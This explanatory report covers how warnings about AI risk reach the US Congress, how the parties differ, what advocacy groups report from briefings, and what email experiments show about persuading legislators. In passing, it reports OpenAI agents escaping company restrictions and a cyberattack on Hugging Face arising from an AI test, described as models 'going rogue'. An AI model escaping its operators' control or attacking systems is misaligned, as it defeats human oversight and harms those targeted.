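# How concerns about AI risk reach the US Congress, and how the two parties differ on them

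## How Congress learns about AI, and what "AI risk" covers

The United States Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House of Representatives. Very few of them trained in computer science or a related field, and they vote on subjects as different as farm subsidies and submarines. Most of what they know about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore comes from their staff, expert witnesses, lobbyists, campaigners, company employees and voters back home. Since 2023, much of what these sources tell Congress has been warnings about "AI risk", which usually means any serious harm that someone expects from AI, from the loss of office jobs to human extinction. How much influence a warning has depends on who in Congress hears it, which harm it concerns and which party controls the chamber at the time.

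### Who handles a new technical subject

Members of Congress rarely take the first meeting on a technical subject. They leave it to their personal staff, known as the congressional office. A House office may have up to 18 permanent employees, some of whom work in the home district. Senate offices are larger. In both, one legislative assistant usually covers several subjects, so the person who hears a warning about AI may also cover telecommunications and trade. A few members have technical backgrounds and need less help. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science; Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI; and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked as a physicist.

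Committees do the detailed work. Each covers its own subjects and has staff who prepare hearings and draft bills, with the majority and minority hiring their staff separately. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills to take up, so the majority largely controls what members hear about. For example, the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), held on December 1 under Republican control, was titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". The minority can invite some witnesses and hold its own events, but it cannot make people attend them. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* page has a menu entry for such events, "Shadow Hearings & Roundtables".

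Congressional offices turn to the Congressional Research Service, a branch of the Library of Congress that works only for Congress, for neutral background. Its analysts answer questions from any member in public reports and confidential memos, and make no recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment used to produce technical forecasts for Congress, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, has since taken on some of that work.

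Party leaders rank above the committees. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader decide what their full chambers vote on and when.

AI fits this arrangement badly. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators who studied the subject in 2023 and 2024, wrote that the technology "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Foster and Lieu have pushed for a House select committee on AI, a temporary committee for that single subject, with subpoena power, which would let it legally compel testimony and documents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says the obstacle may be their fellow Democrats, since those on committees that already oversee AI would have to share that oversight.

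### Where a warning can stop

In May 2023, scientists and technology executives signed an open letter stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reports that the signers included top executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Lieu also signed the letter.

Few warnings have signatures like those. An advocate usually raises a concern in a short meeting with a legislative assistant, and it usually goes no further, because the assistant has no duty to pass it on. If the assistant thinks the subject is worth the member's time, they write a memo on what the advocate wants, who opposes it and what the member might do.

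Such memos seldom become public, but an unusual one did in November 2026, when the Washington Sun reported on Caucus Pulse, an AI program that an aide to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had built to follow colleagues' posts. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a memo that the program generated in September, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned with a public warning. The memo's advice was to pursue "hearings/oversight" rather than a bill, and to avoid echoing the researcher, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his reasoning. At best it is an imitation of staff advice that considers a warning's political drawbacks alongside its merits.

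A letter is the easiest public step, since a member can send one without a vote. LaCasse reports that in September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions about a cyberattack, with a deadline of October 1. A hearing is harder to arrange because a committee chair must agree to schedule it.

The extinction warning received some attention in Congress. The Senate working group devoted one of its closed-door forums in the fall of 2023 to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". But the policy roadmap the senators published in May 2024 and its associated material mentioned existential risk only once, by Roll Call's count, in a remark that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm and others were more optimistic. The senators left legislation to the committees.

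Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so introducing one proves little. Members introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress and enact a few hundred at most. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three other senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Earlier warnings had been about extinction, but the four senators wanted to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which are easier to picture and are the responsibility of existing agencies. Romney told Roll Call not to expect a law that year, "because we move as slow as molasses". He and his allies introduced a bill in December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended, as all unfinished bills do.

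With more time, the bill would have gone to a committee. Most bills stop there because the chair never schedules a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill that gets through committee then goes to the floor. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. They could do little more than ask, because the minority can force a vote only by collecting signatures from a majority of the House, including members of the other party. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes to advance, which *Republicans regain control of the Senate* (GZERO Media) described as a limit on the Republican majority of 2025. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto with a two-thirds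 vote in each chamber.

Experienced members usually try to get around these obstacles by attaching a provision to a bill that has to pass. In 2024, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, added a provision to the annual defense policy bill requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It addressed one part of the extinction warning, and Lieu said he was still gathering data on the rest.

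### The harms that lawmakers call AI risk

Two members of Congress who both say they worry about AI may have different harms in mind. The main harms differ in what would have to happen for them to occur, what Congress could do about them, and who would do it.

| Harm | What people fear | Remedies under discussion | Senate committees with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop; at the extreme, advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans | Independent testing, licensing, limits on AI that improves itself, a pause | Commerce, though no committee has a settled claim |
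| Misuse | People use AI to carry out cyberattacks or to build biological or chemical weapons | Tests for dangerous abilities, security rules | Homeland Security, Armed Services, Intelligence |
| Losing to China | China gains a military or economic lead through better AI | Export controls on chips, research money, light regulation at home | Banking, Foreign Relations, Armed Services |
| Job loss | Employers replace workers faster than the workers can find other jobs | Better data on layoffs, retraining, income support | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
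| Harm to children | Chatbots and image generators expose minors to abuse, sexual content or unhealthy attachment | Age checks, duties on product design, lawsuits | Commerce, Judiciary |
| Financial collapse | Spending on AI outruns what it earns, and the losses spread to lenders and savers | Disclosure, oversight of the sector's financing | Banking |

The categories of AI risk sometimes overlap. The cyberattack that prompted Hawley's letter, on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, grew out of a test that OpenAI was running. Someone focused on cybersecurity would see a break-in, but Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", which is a concern about loss of control. A member of Congress may act on one of these concerns while dismissing the other, even when both arise from the same event.

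Some of the harms also rest on opposite predictions. Extinction is a concern if AI becomes enormously capable, while financial collapse, in its simplest form, is a concern if AI disappoints its investors. A senator who thinks the technology is overblown has good reason to ask about loans for data centers but none to ask about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A senator can take both risks seriously, since nobody knows which prediction is right, but that requires thinking in probabilities, and constituents at town halls usually want a firmer answer.

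The remedies for these concerns also conflict. Someone who fears above all that China will overtake the United States has a reason to resist a pause in American development, even if they also worry about loss of control. Export controls fit that fear much better, and Republicans have been willing to confront their own side over them. When the chip maker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, after input from senior government officials, three House Republicans responded that neither his return nor the company's internal investigation removed "the national security threats and questions that must be addressed". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the three beside Democrats who were demanding answers from Nvidia. This does not show that any of the three Republicans favors safety tests for AI models.

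Members of Congress can see layoffs in their districts, and the people laid off vote there. Extinction from AI is only a prediction, so the case for taking it seriously depends on trusting experts, who disagree in front of Congress. Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk to humanity and that the country did not need a licensing regime, according to Roll Call. IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, so it conceded that there were harms, but it disputed the existential risk that would have justified a license.

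Many politicians group the harms together. In a letter released on November 19 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed vanishing entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism, and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI that improves itself without human direction. He mentioned neither China nor harm to children. One letter cannot establish that he is indifferent to either, but it shows what he expected to persuade the two colleagues he was writing to, who were competing to lead the Senate.

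### From the 2023 forums to the 2026 midterms

Congress made its first collective effort to learn about AI in 2023. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. After three briefings that summer, one of them classified, the group held nine AI Insight Forums in the fall with more than 150 experts from companies, universities, labor unions and civil rights groups. The senators moderated and let the guests argue with one another. Their roadmap contained no bill of its own, but it called for at least $32 billion a year in federal money for non-defense AI innovation and asked committees to consider laws on subjects from worker retraining to child sexual abuse material.

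The House followed in February 2024 with a task force of 12 members from each party, led by Obernolte and Lieu. That December the task force published more than 80 recommendations and advised Congress to proceed in small steps, leaving most regulation to the agencies that already supervised each industry. In both chambers the two parties were still learning about AI together, which became harder as their differences grew.

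The task force reported after the November 2024 election, in which Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House by 220 seats to 215 (Roll Call, 2024). The election changed who would act on the task force's advice, because Republicans chaired every committee and scheduled every floor vote through 2025 and 2026.

That ends on January 3, 2027. In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still open on November 24, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). House Democrats nominated Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van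 Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen had campaigned partly on AI. His plan included a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026).

The new majority gains the committee chairs, the larger share of committee staff, subpoena power and control of the floor. A warning that could lead only to a letter in 2026 may get a hearing in 2027. If the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold, 56 Democrats will still need four Republicans to pass a law, even when they all agree. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Democrats also disagree among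 themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (June 2026) described one camp that sought compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can directly observe a member of Congress changing their mind, so anyone studying which warnings work has to rely on indirect evidence. Advocates publish accounts of their own meetings, but they choose which meetings to describe and may mistake a staffer's politeness for agreement. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but they mostly measure small responses, such as opening an email, and often study state legislators. Lobbying and election records show sums of money but not what people said in meetings. Hearings and letters are public, so members are also addressing voters and the media, and a chair chooses the subject of a hearing. Counts of members' positions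 depend on how the counter classifies vague statements and treats members who have made no statement. Bills and votes come closest to action, but introducing a bill takes almost no effort or political risk, and leaders allow so few votes on AI that most members have hardly any record.

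## What advocates report from meetings with congressional offices

Anyone can ask a congressional office for a meeting. Since 2023, campaigners who worry that AI could cause human extinction have held hundreds of these meetings, and people from four organizations have described them. The Center for AI Safety is the nonprofit that released the May 2023 extinction statement. The Center for AI Policy, a separate group, lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. ControlAI started in Britain and wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. PauseAI trains volunteers to visit their own representatives. All four describe similar half-hour meetings with similar kinds of staffers, but they disagree about how much to ask for.

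### How a briefing works

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* gives the fullest description of such meetings. In it, hath interviews Akash, who went to Washington in May 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Akash was helping the center answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability, and he wanted to know what Congress would think of the ideas. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI policy. Most people he asked in the field had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

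To get meetings, he sent a mass email to staffers who handled technology. The short email said where he worked, what the center did, and that he was writing the comment. Enough staffers replied that he had about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. He credits the timing more than the email. ChatGPT was six months old, offices had no settled position on AI, and staffers wanted someone to explain what a large language model was.

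PauseAI relies on constituents instead, and its *US Lobby Guide* is a manual for people with almost no experience of advocacy. The guide argues that visits are worthwhile because members want to win re-election and so need to know what their voters think, but very few voters come in to tell them.

The people Akash met were mostly legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff, though a few were legislative directors. Over the two months, staffers introduced him to only two members of Congress. According to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee's account from 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the center, estimated that the average staffer can think about AI for only 20 to 30 minutes a year. His estimate is for staffers who cover many subjects; in offices with a strong interest in AI, some spend hours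 a week on it.

Akash usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions. Most wanted him to start, so he introduced the center, said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for regulation and stopped. After the extinction statement was released, he mentioned that too. Some staffers then asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few did.

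Volunteers work from a tighter script. Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* divides a 30-minute meeting into two minutes of thanks, five on who is worried, seven on why the technology is hard to control, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and the request. Putting the names before the argument makes sense because a staffer cannot easily judge a stranger's view of neural networks but will recognize a Nobel laureate. Torres also supplies replies to common objections, but not all of the replies are sound. If a staffer says that experts disagree, the volunteer is supposed to answer that they disagree only about how large the risk is and how soon it will come. That overstates the agreement, since some experts doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival at all.

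Advocates usually leave a document with the office. Akash had helped write a policy comment of more than 20 pages, which he later thought was far too long, and halfway through the trip he started carrying a one-page summary. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides a four-page handout on who is worried, how fast AI is improving, how AI systems have misbehaved and what the government could do. Torres's handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the dangers of AI.

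Staffers eventually ask what the visitor wants. Many asked Akash for draft legislation, but he had only a proposal for licensing. He came to think that offices would have taken him more seriously if he had brought a short bill. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a British parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up possible next steps much earlier. Torres gives American volunteers three requests to make of congressional offices, which vary widely in scope: a briefing for the office, possibly including a classified one from the intelligence agencies; a ban on superintelligence under existing national security powers; and an international treaty.

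After the comment was finished, Akash wrote to everyone he had met, adding a personal note for staffers who had shown strong interest. He learned more from what the staffers did next than from how they acted in the meetings. Some sent him work their offices were drafting or referred him to colleagues. These staffers were a minority, but he thinks they account for most of what he achieved.

### What the meetings led to

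The groups mostly report their work as counts, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Group | Period | What it counted | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (one associate) | May–June 2023 | About 50–70 staff meetings; introductions to 2 members | Licensing for the most capable AI models |
| Center for AI Policy | Mid-2023 to 2025 | 406 meetings; 8 panel briefings for more than 150 staffers | Mandatory independent audits, with power to block a release |
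| ControlAI, in the US | Mid-2025 to spring 2026 | Staff at more than 90 offices; 18 members | Global prohibition on superintelligence |
| PauseAI US | One conference in 2026 | Meetings arranged for at least 60 people | Treaty halting the development of frontier models |

The effect of a meeting is hard to judge because staffers are polite to everyone. Akash pointed out that no staffer would ever tell him that he had wasted their time. He found that many were worried about extinction and glad that somebody else was working on it, but had no intention of doing so themselves. In about 10% of offices, he heard that the member was keen on AI and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help move a bill, one working for a Republican and three for Democrats. He saw no trait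 that predicted who they would be, and four people are far too few to support a comparison between the parties.

Even the 10% is probably too high for Congress as a whole, because the offices that answered a cold email about AI were presumably more interested in it than the ones that ignored it. The offices that answered may also have been less powerful. A reader who had tried similar work in 2018 commented on the dialogue that the least influential members have the staffers who are easiest to meet, and that bills take shape around committee chairs, whom Akash had not mentioned. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important, especially to anyone pushing a particular bill.

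Akash introduced several of his friendliest contacts to Thomas Larsen, who was then setting up the Center for AI Policy. The group had resources Akash had lacked, including a full draft bill and eventually a staff of ten. A former employee concedes that "we don't really know" whether its 406 meetings had any impact.

The center's best evidence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to bills they were drafting. Some edits would have given a safety office more power, and others would have protected its officials' financial independence. An accepted edit is stronger evidence of influence than a friendly meeting because it changes the bill's text. But none of the three bills passed, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the center kept the offices' names confidential, as is customary in Washington.

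The center's other successes are harder to attribute to its work. It endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, after he pledged to make AI safety a priority. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that resembled the center's questionnaire for candidates. He may have taken the idea from the questionnaire. But a candidate who makes such a pledge is already interested in the subject, and Kean might have sent the same letter without the center's help.

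To find out whether its meetings had any effect, a group would have to visit a randomly chosen half of a set of offices and compare what the two halves did afterwards. Researchers have run tests of this kind with emails to legislators, but none of these advocacy groups did so with its meetings. The groups also chose which successes to publish, often while asking for donations.

The accounts are more convincing about what staffers did not know. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met with at least five offices in December 2024 whose staff were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. Some of those offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee. In April 2025 the director of a member's district office asked the same advocate for something to help explain what a data center was. A meeting can fill gaps like these in minutes, whether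 or not the office then acts on what it learned.

### Demonstrations and volunteers

Some staffers will not take a meeting about catastrophic risks from AI but will come to an event. The Center for AI Policy held panels on subjects that offices already followed, such as education, cybersecurity and the workforce, and used them to meet staffers who had never heard of the group.

On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy tried showing the dangers of AI instead of describing them. Student and research groups from 14 universities set up interactive demonstrations in the Rayburn House Office Building, where many representatives have their offices. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), visitors tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented where drones had been deployed. Many staffers came. The center named one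 member who attended, the former physicist Bill Foster, who stayed for about half an hour. He was among the members who least needed to be taught about these risks, so his visit is weak evidence that demonstrations persuade doubters.

The students were also useful as constituents. Congressional offices had kept asking the center which part of the public it represented, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. The center expanded its network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall of 2025, but it closed before it could do so.

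PauseAI US has since done something similar on a smaller scale. In 2026 it held a conference in Washington for volunteers from states including New York, Idaho and Alaska. They made signs, attended a lobbying workshop, visited congressional offices and protested in front of the Capitol. One organizer arranged meetings for at least 60 people. The group told volunteers to open by asking the member of Congress to support a global treaty halting the development of frontier models and to make a public statement about extinction risk. Volunteers also asked members of the relevant committees for a hearing.

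One participant tried five offices over two days, all belonging to Democrats. Nobody was free at one of them. At the other four he spoke with staffers, who asked good questions, such as how soon he expected the dangerous systems to arrive, but he could not tell what they really thought. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had planned to attend but was delayed by a vote and could only stop by to say hello. Because Republicans controlled the committees, these Democrats could do little about hearings. A Democratic majority in 2027 would make a request for hearings more useful.

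### ControlAI's British figures

Torres tells American volunteers that his advice draws on "140+ congressional briefings", but those briefings took place in the United Kingdom. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, held them between September 2024 and February 2026. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She briefed the parliamentarian directly in 126 of the 140 and met only staff in the other 14.

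ControlAI follows a fixed sequence. It emails lawmakers without an introduction, briefs those who agree to meet, and asks each to sign a short statement. It then encourages signatories to speak in public and to act in Parliament. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. The list grew steadily to 40 or 50 names, and then the work got easier as signatories began introducing colleagues.

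According to lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 5, 2026. They also report that 48.5% of politicians who had not supported the cause before a briefing signed afterwards. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

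The 48.5% signing rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. The 125 signatories are about 9% of all parliamentarians in the legislatures ControlAI approached. Even if each of the roughly 160 meetings had been with a different politician, a 48.5% rate would give only about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 must have signed without a meeting.

The figure is also hard to apply to Congress. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Members of the Lords never face an election, so signing carries less political risk for them. The nearest equivalents to US representatives are the signatories in the Commons, about 46 of its 650 members.

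ControlAI has secured briefings with many congressional offices, but it has reached lawmakers themselves less often than in Britain or Canada. Andrea (2026), writing for the organization, reports that it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six, by March 2026 with little more than one full-time employee. In Britain, nine in ten briefings reached the politician, who could sign on the spot. In the US, by lgonza's count, ControlAI had briefed 18 members over about nine months. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about the same time.

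An American staffer cannot sign anything. At best, they write a memo, and the member decides later without having heard the argument firsthand. If the British rate held for the 18 members ControlAI met, about nine would become supporters. The rate cannot be applied to offices where only staff attended. On its page about its American work, ControlAI gives counts of briefings and messages but not of signatures.

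García Martínez had also expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but she found that party made little difference to a meeting, and less than whether the member had a background in computer science or a child working in technology. American advocates would like the same to be true of Congress. It may not be, because a Republican who backs a ban in 2026 contradicts the president, whereas the British members who signed in 2025 were not going against their party leaders.

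### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also gives voters a tool for writing to their representatives. Its American page lists more than 195,000 messages to "elected officials". Andrea's report on the period to January 2026 gave an earlier total of more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, from more than 30,000 people. That is about five messages each, so the totals make the movement look larger than it is. Most of the messages were probably from Americans, since about three quarters of ControlAI's mailing list is in the US and British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 by the spring of 2026. If all 195,000 had gone to Congress in equal shares, each member would have received about 360.

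The only estimate of what such messages achieve comes from Britain. Lgonza and the co-author credit the 10,000 British emails with 5 to 10 signatures, roughly one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That rate is low, but the emails cost ControlAI very little and may also have persuaded other politicians to accept a meeting. García Martínez thinks the emails helped by making the subject harder for members to overlook. The Center for AI Policy's former employee looked into research on citizens lobbying their legislators and found it mostly weak, with some reason to think such lobbying works.

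### How much to ask for

The Center for AI Policy believed that it had found the limit of what Congress would listen to. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most capable AI models and allowed a small federal office to block the release of any model whose audit fell short. Staffers took the bill seriously, and some invited the center back to meet more senior colleagues. When its lobbyists raised a ban or a pause on superintelligence research, staffers looked blank and the meeting soon ended. The center's leaders thought that a global moratorium would probably do more than audits to prevent extinction, if anyone could enact and enforce it. But they saw no way to bring one about, and preferred to make some progress on a weaker policy.

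ControlAI thinks advocates who soften their message give up too early. Andrea describes its method as telling lawmakers about superintelligence "without mincing words". When García Martínez first showed the British statement to staffers and members of Parliament, they all told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians then signed it. She concluded that a handful of early opinions is a small sample, even when they all agree, and that advocates should need much more evidence before dropping a central point. She also favors plain speech because people who hear different versions of an argument stop trusting whoever is making it.

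Akash moved toward this view. In 2023 he listed loss of control among other dangers and rarely dwelt on it, but looking back, he would have emphasized it more. He thought AI safety advocates in Washington discouraged one another from being direct, although he accepted that some would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

An advocate has to decide both how to describe the danger and what remedy to propose, and the two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. The British statement describes the danger bluntly but calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a politician could sign it while opposing a ban. García Martínez turned to prohibition later, as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. Her results are therefore good evidence that politicians will sign a statement that uses the word "extinction", but poor evidence that a first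 meeting should open with a call for a ban. The Center for AI Policy also spoke openly about catastrophe, but its meetings ended because of the remedy it proposed.

The center's experience also came earlier. It ended in the spring of 2025, and ControlAI began work in the US a few months later, when more capable AI systems were on the market, and made a different argument. Connor Leahy, its US director, told PauseAI's volunteers about a rude staffer who asked whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy agreed that it would be foolish for the US to stop alone, and said he wanted a negotiated deal like those of the Cold War. By his account, this answer at least made the staffer think. If he is right, some of the blank looks the center got may have been a response to the idea of the US pausing alone.

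### The ban bill as a test

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The center had thought Congress would not discuss such a proposal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

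The bill shows that a ban is no longer too strange for a member of Congress to propose, but not that briefings made the difference. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, justifies the bill by recent events, above all the escape of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents from the company's restrictions in July, and mentions no advocacy group. Leaders of the Center for AI Policy had expected something like this, because they thought Congress would act on extinction risk only after a mass movement had formed or after a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster bad enough to change politics but not bad enough to end government. They may have been right about staffers in 2024, and events in 2026 may then have changed the situation.

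The bill's poor prospects support the case for asking Congress for less. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Both sponsors come from the left. Around the same time, the news site Semafor reported a growing behind-the-scenes consensus for a more modest, bipartisan Senate bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that he wanted "a more measured approach". However, some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, and a milder proposal might not have prompted them to speak.

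The groups that want a ban also ask for smaller measures. PauseAI's volunteers had the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, as a fallback for offices that would not discuss a treaty. ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a way to intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, lists ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's backers. But ControlAI refuses to support measures that do not address extinction risk, and it considers a moratorium on data centers, which Sanders favors, to be one of them.

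## Experiments and statistical tests of what moves legislators

Advocates cannot know how an office would have reacted to a different pitch, even when they leave a meeting with a firm impression of which pitch works. In randomized experiments, researchers send different messages to randomly assigned groups of offices, so a large enough difference in the groups' responses can be attributed to the message. Most of these experiments use email because meetings are slow to arrange and hard to standardize.

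### Emails about AI to state legislators

The best evidence on AI comes from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the country. Each office received one of six emails. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank with a link to its website. Each of these three kinds came in two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. One of the competition stories was about the United States and China, and one of the ethics stories was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software.

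The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers were surprised that the two were about equally effective, because most proposals for improving AI policy call for more technical expertise in government.

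The choice between the competition and ethics frames made no difference to engagement, and Schiff and Schiff write in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that this was true "regardless of political party". That is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise ethical concerns with Republicans, but the finding covers only those two frames. Republicans and Democrats might still respond differently to stories, and experiments on other subjects suggest that they sometimes do.

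Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and also in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Congress has far more staff than a typical state legislature, which suggests its members would engage more, but it has also heard a great deal about AI since 2021, which suggests they would engage less.

The control email contained little about AI, and its link led to an organization's home page, which a busy staffer has no particular reason to visit. The 28% and 34% rises over the control therefore show only that an email about AI does better than one that introduces the sender. The comparison between stories and expert information is more useful to advocates, since they would never send the control email, and those two did almost equally well.

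### What a 34% rise amounts to

Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate of engagement. The abstract and the blog summary don't report that rate, so they don't show how many offices responded. A similar mailing gives a rough idea of the likely rate. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment, and 3.2% clicked on a link in the first email.

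Suppose the same share of Schiff and Schiff's control offices engaged, and suppose each kind of email went to a third of the 7,300 offices, or about 2,430. Then:

- the control email engaged 78 offices (3.2% of 2,430);
- expert information engaged about 100, or 22 more;
- stories engaged about 104, or 26 more.

On these assumptions, a 34% rise means about one extra office in every hundred. If the control rate had been 10%, stories would have engaged 83 extra offices, or three to four in every hundred. Most offices would have ignored either email, but advocates still have reason to choose the more effective one because it costs no more to send.

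### Plain messages and local costs

Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025) tested other common advocacy techniques in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change*. In four trials of 6,642 to 7,620 recipients each, they measured how many policymakers clicked on a fact sheet about climate change. Some emails appealed to social norms, some emphasized numbers and some used emotional language. In all four trials, the plain email did better than those using an advocacy technique.

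This is compatible with the AI experiment, because none of the techniques was a story and the two studies used different controls. The plain climate email offered a fact sheet, so it was closer to Schiff and Schiff's expert information than to their control. Together, the studies suggest that advocates should offer something substantial and be wary of embellishing it.

Purtle and colleagues tested whether legislators give a problem more attention when they see what it costs their own state. In March and April 2021 they emailed legislators about child abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences. Some received national figures, some received figures for their own state, and some received state figures plus the cost to the state's public services.

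In the first mailing, Democrats were more likely to open the email that mentioned costs (28.4%) than the one with national figures (19.3%). Republicans opened the two at almost the same rate (17.4% and 17.8%). State figures without costs put Republicans off, and only 11.3% opened that email. Yet in earlier surveys, Republican legislators had been especially likely to call local data and economic evidence important. Advocates who ask staffers what they want to see may therefore not learn what will get their attention.

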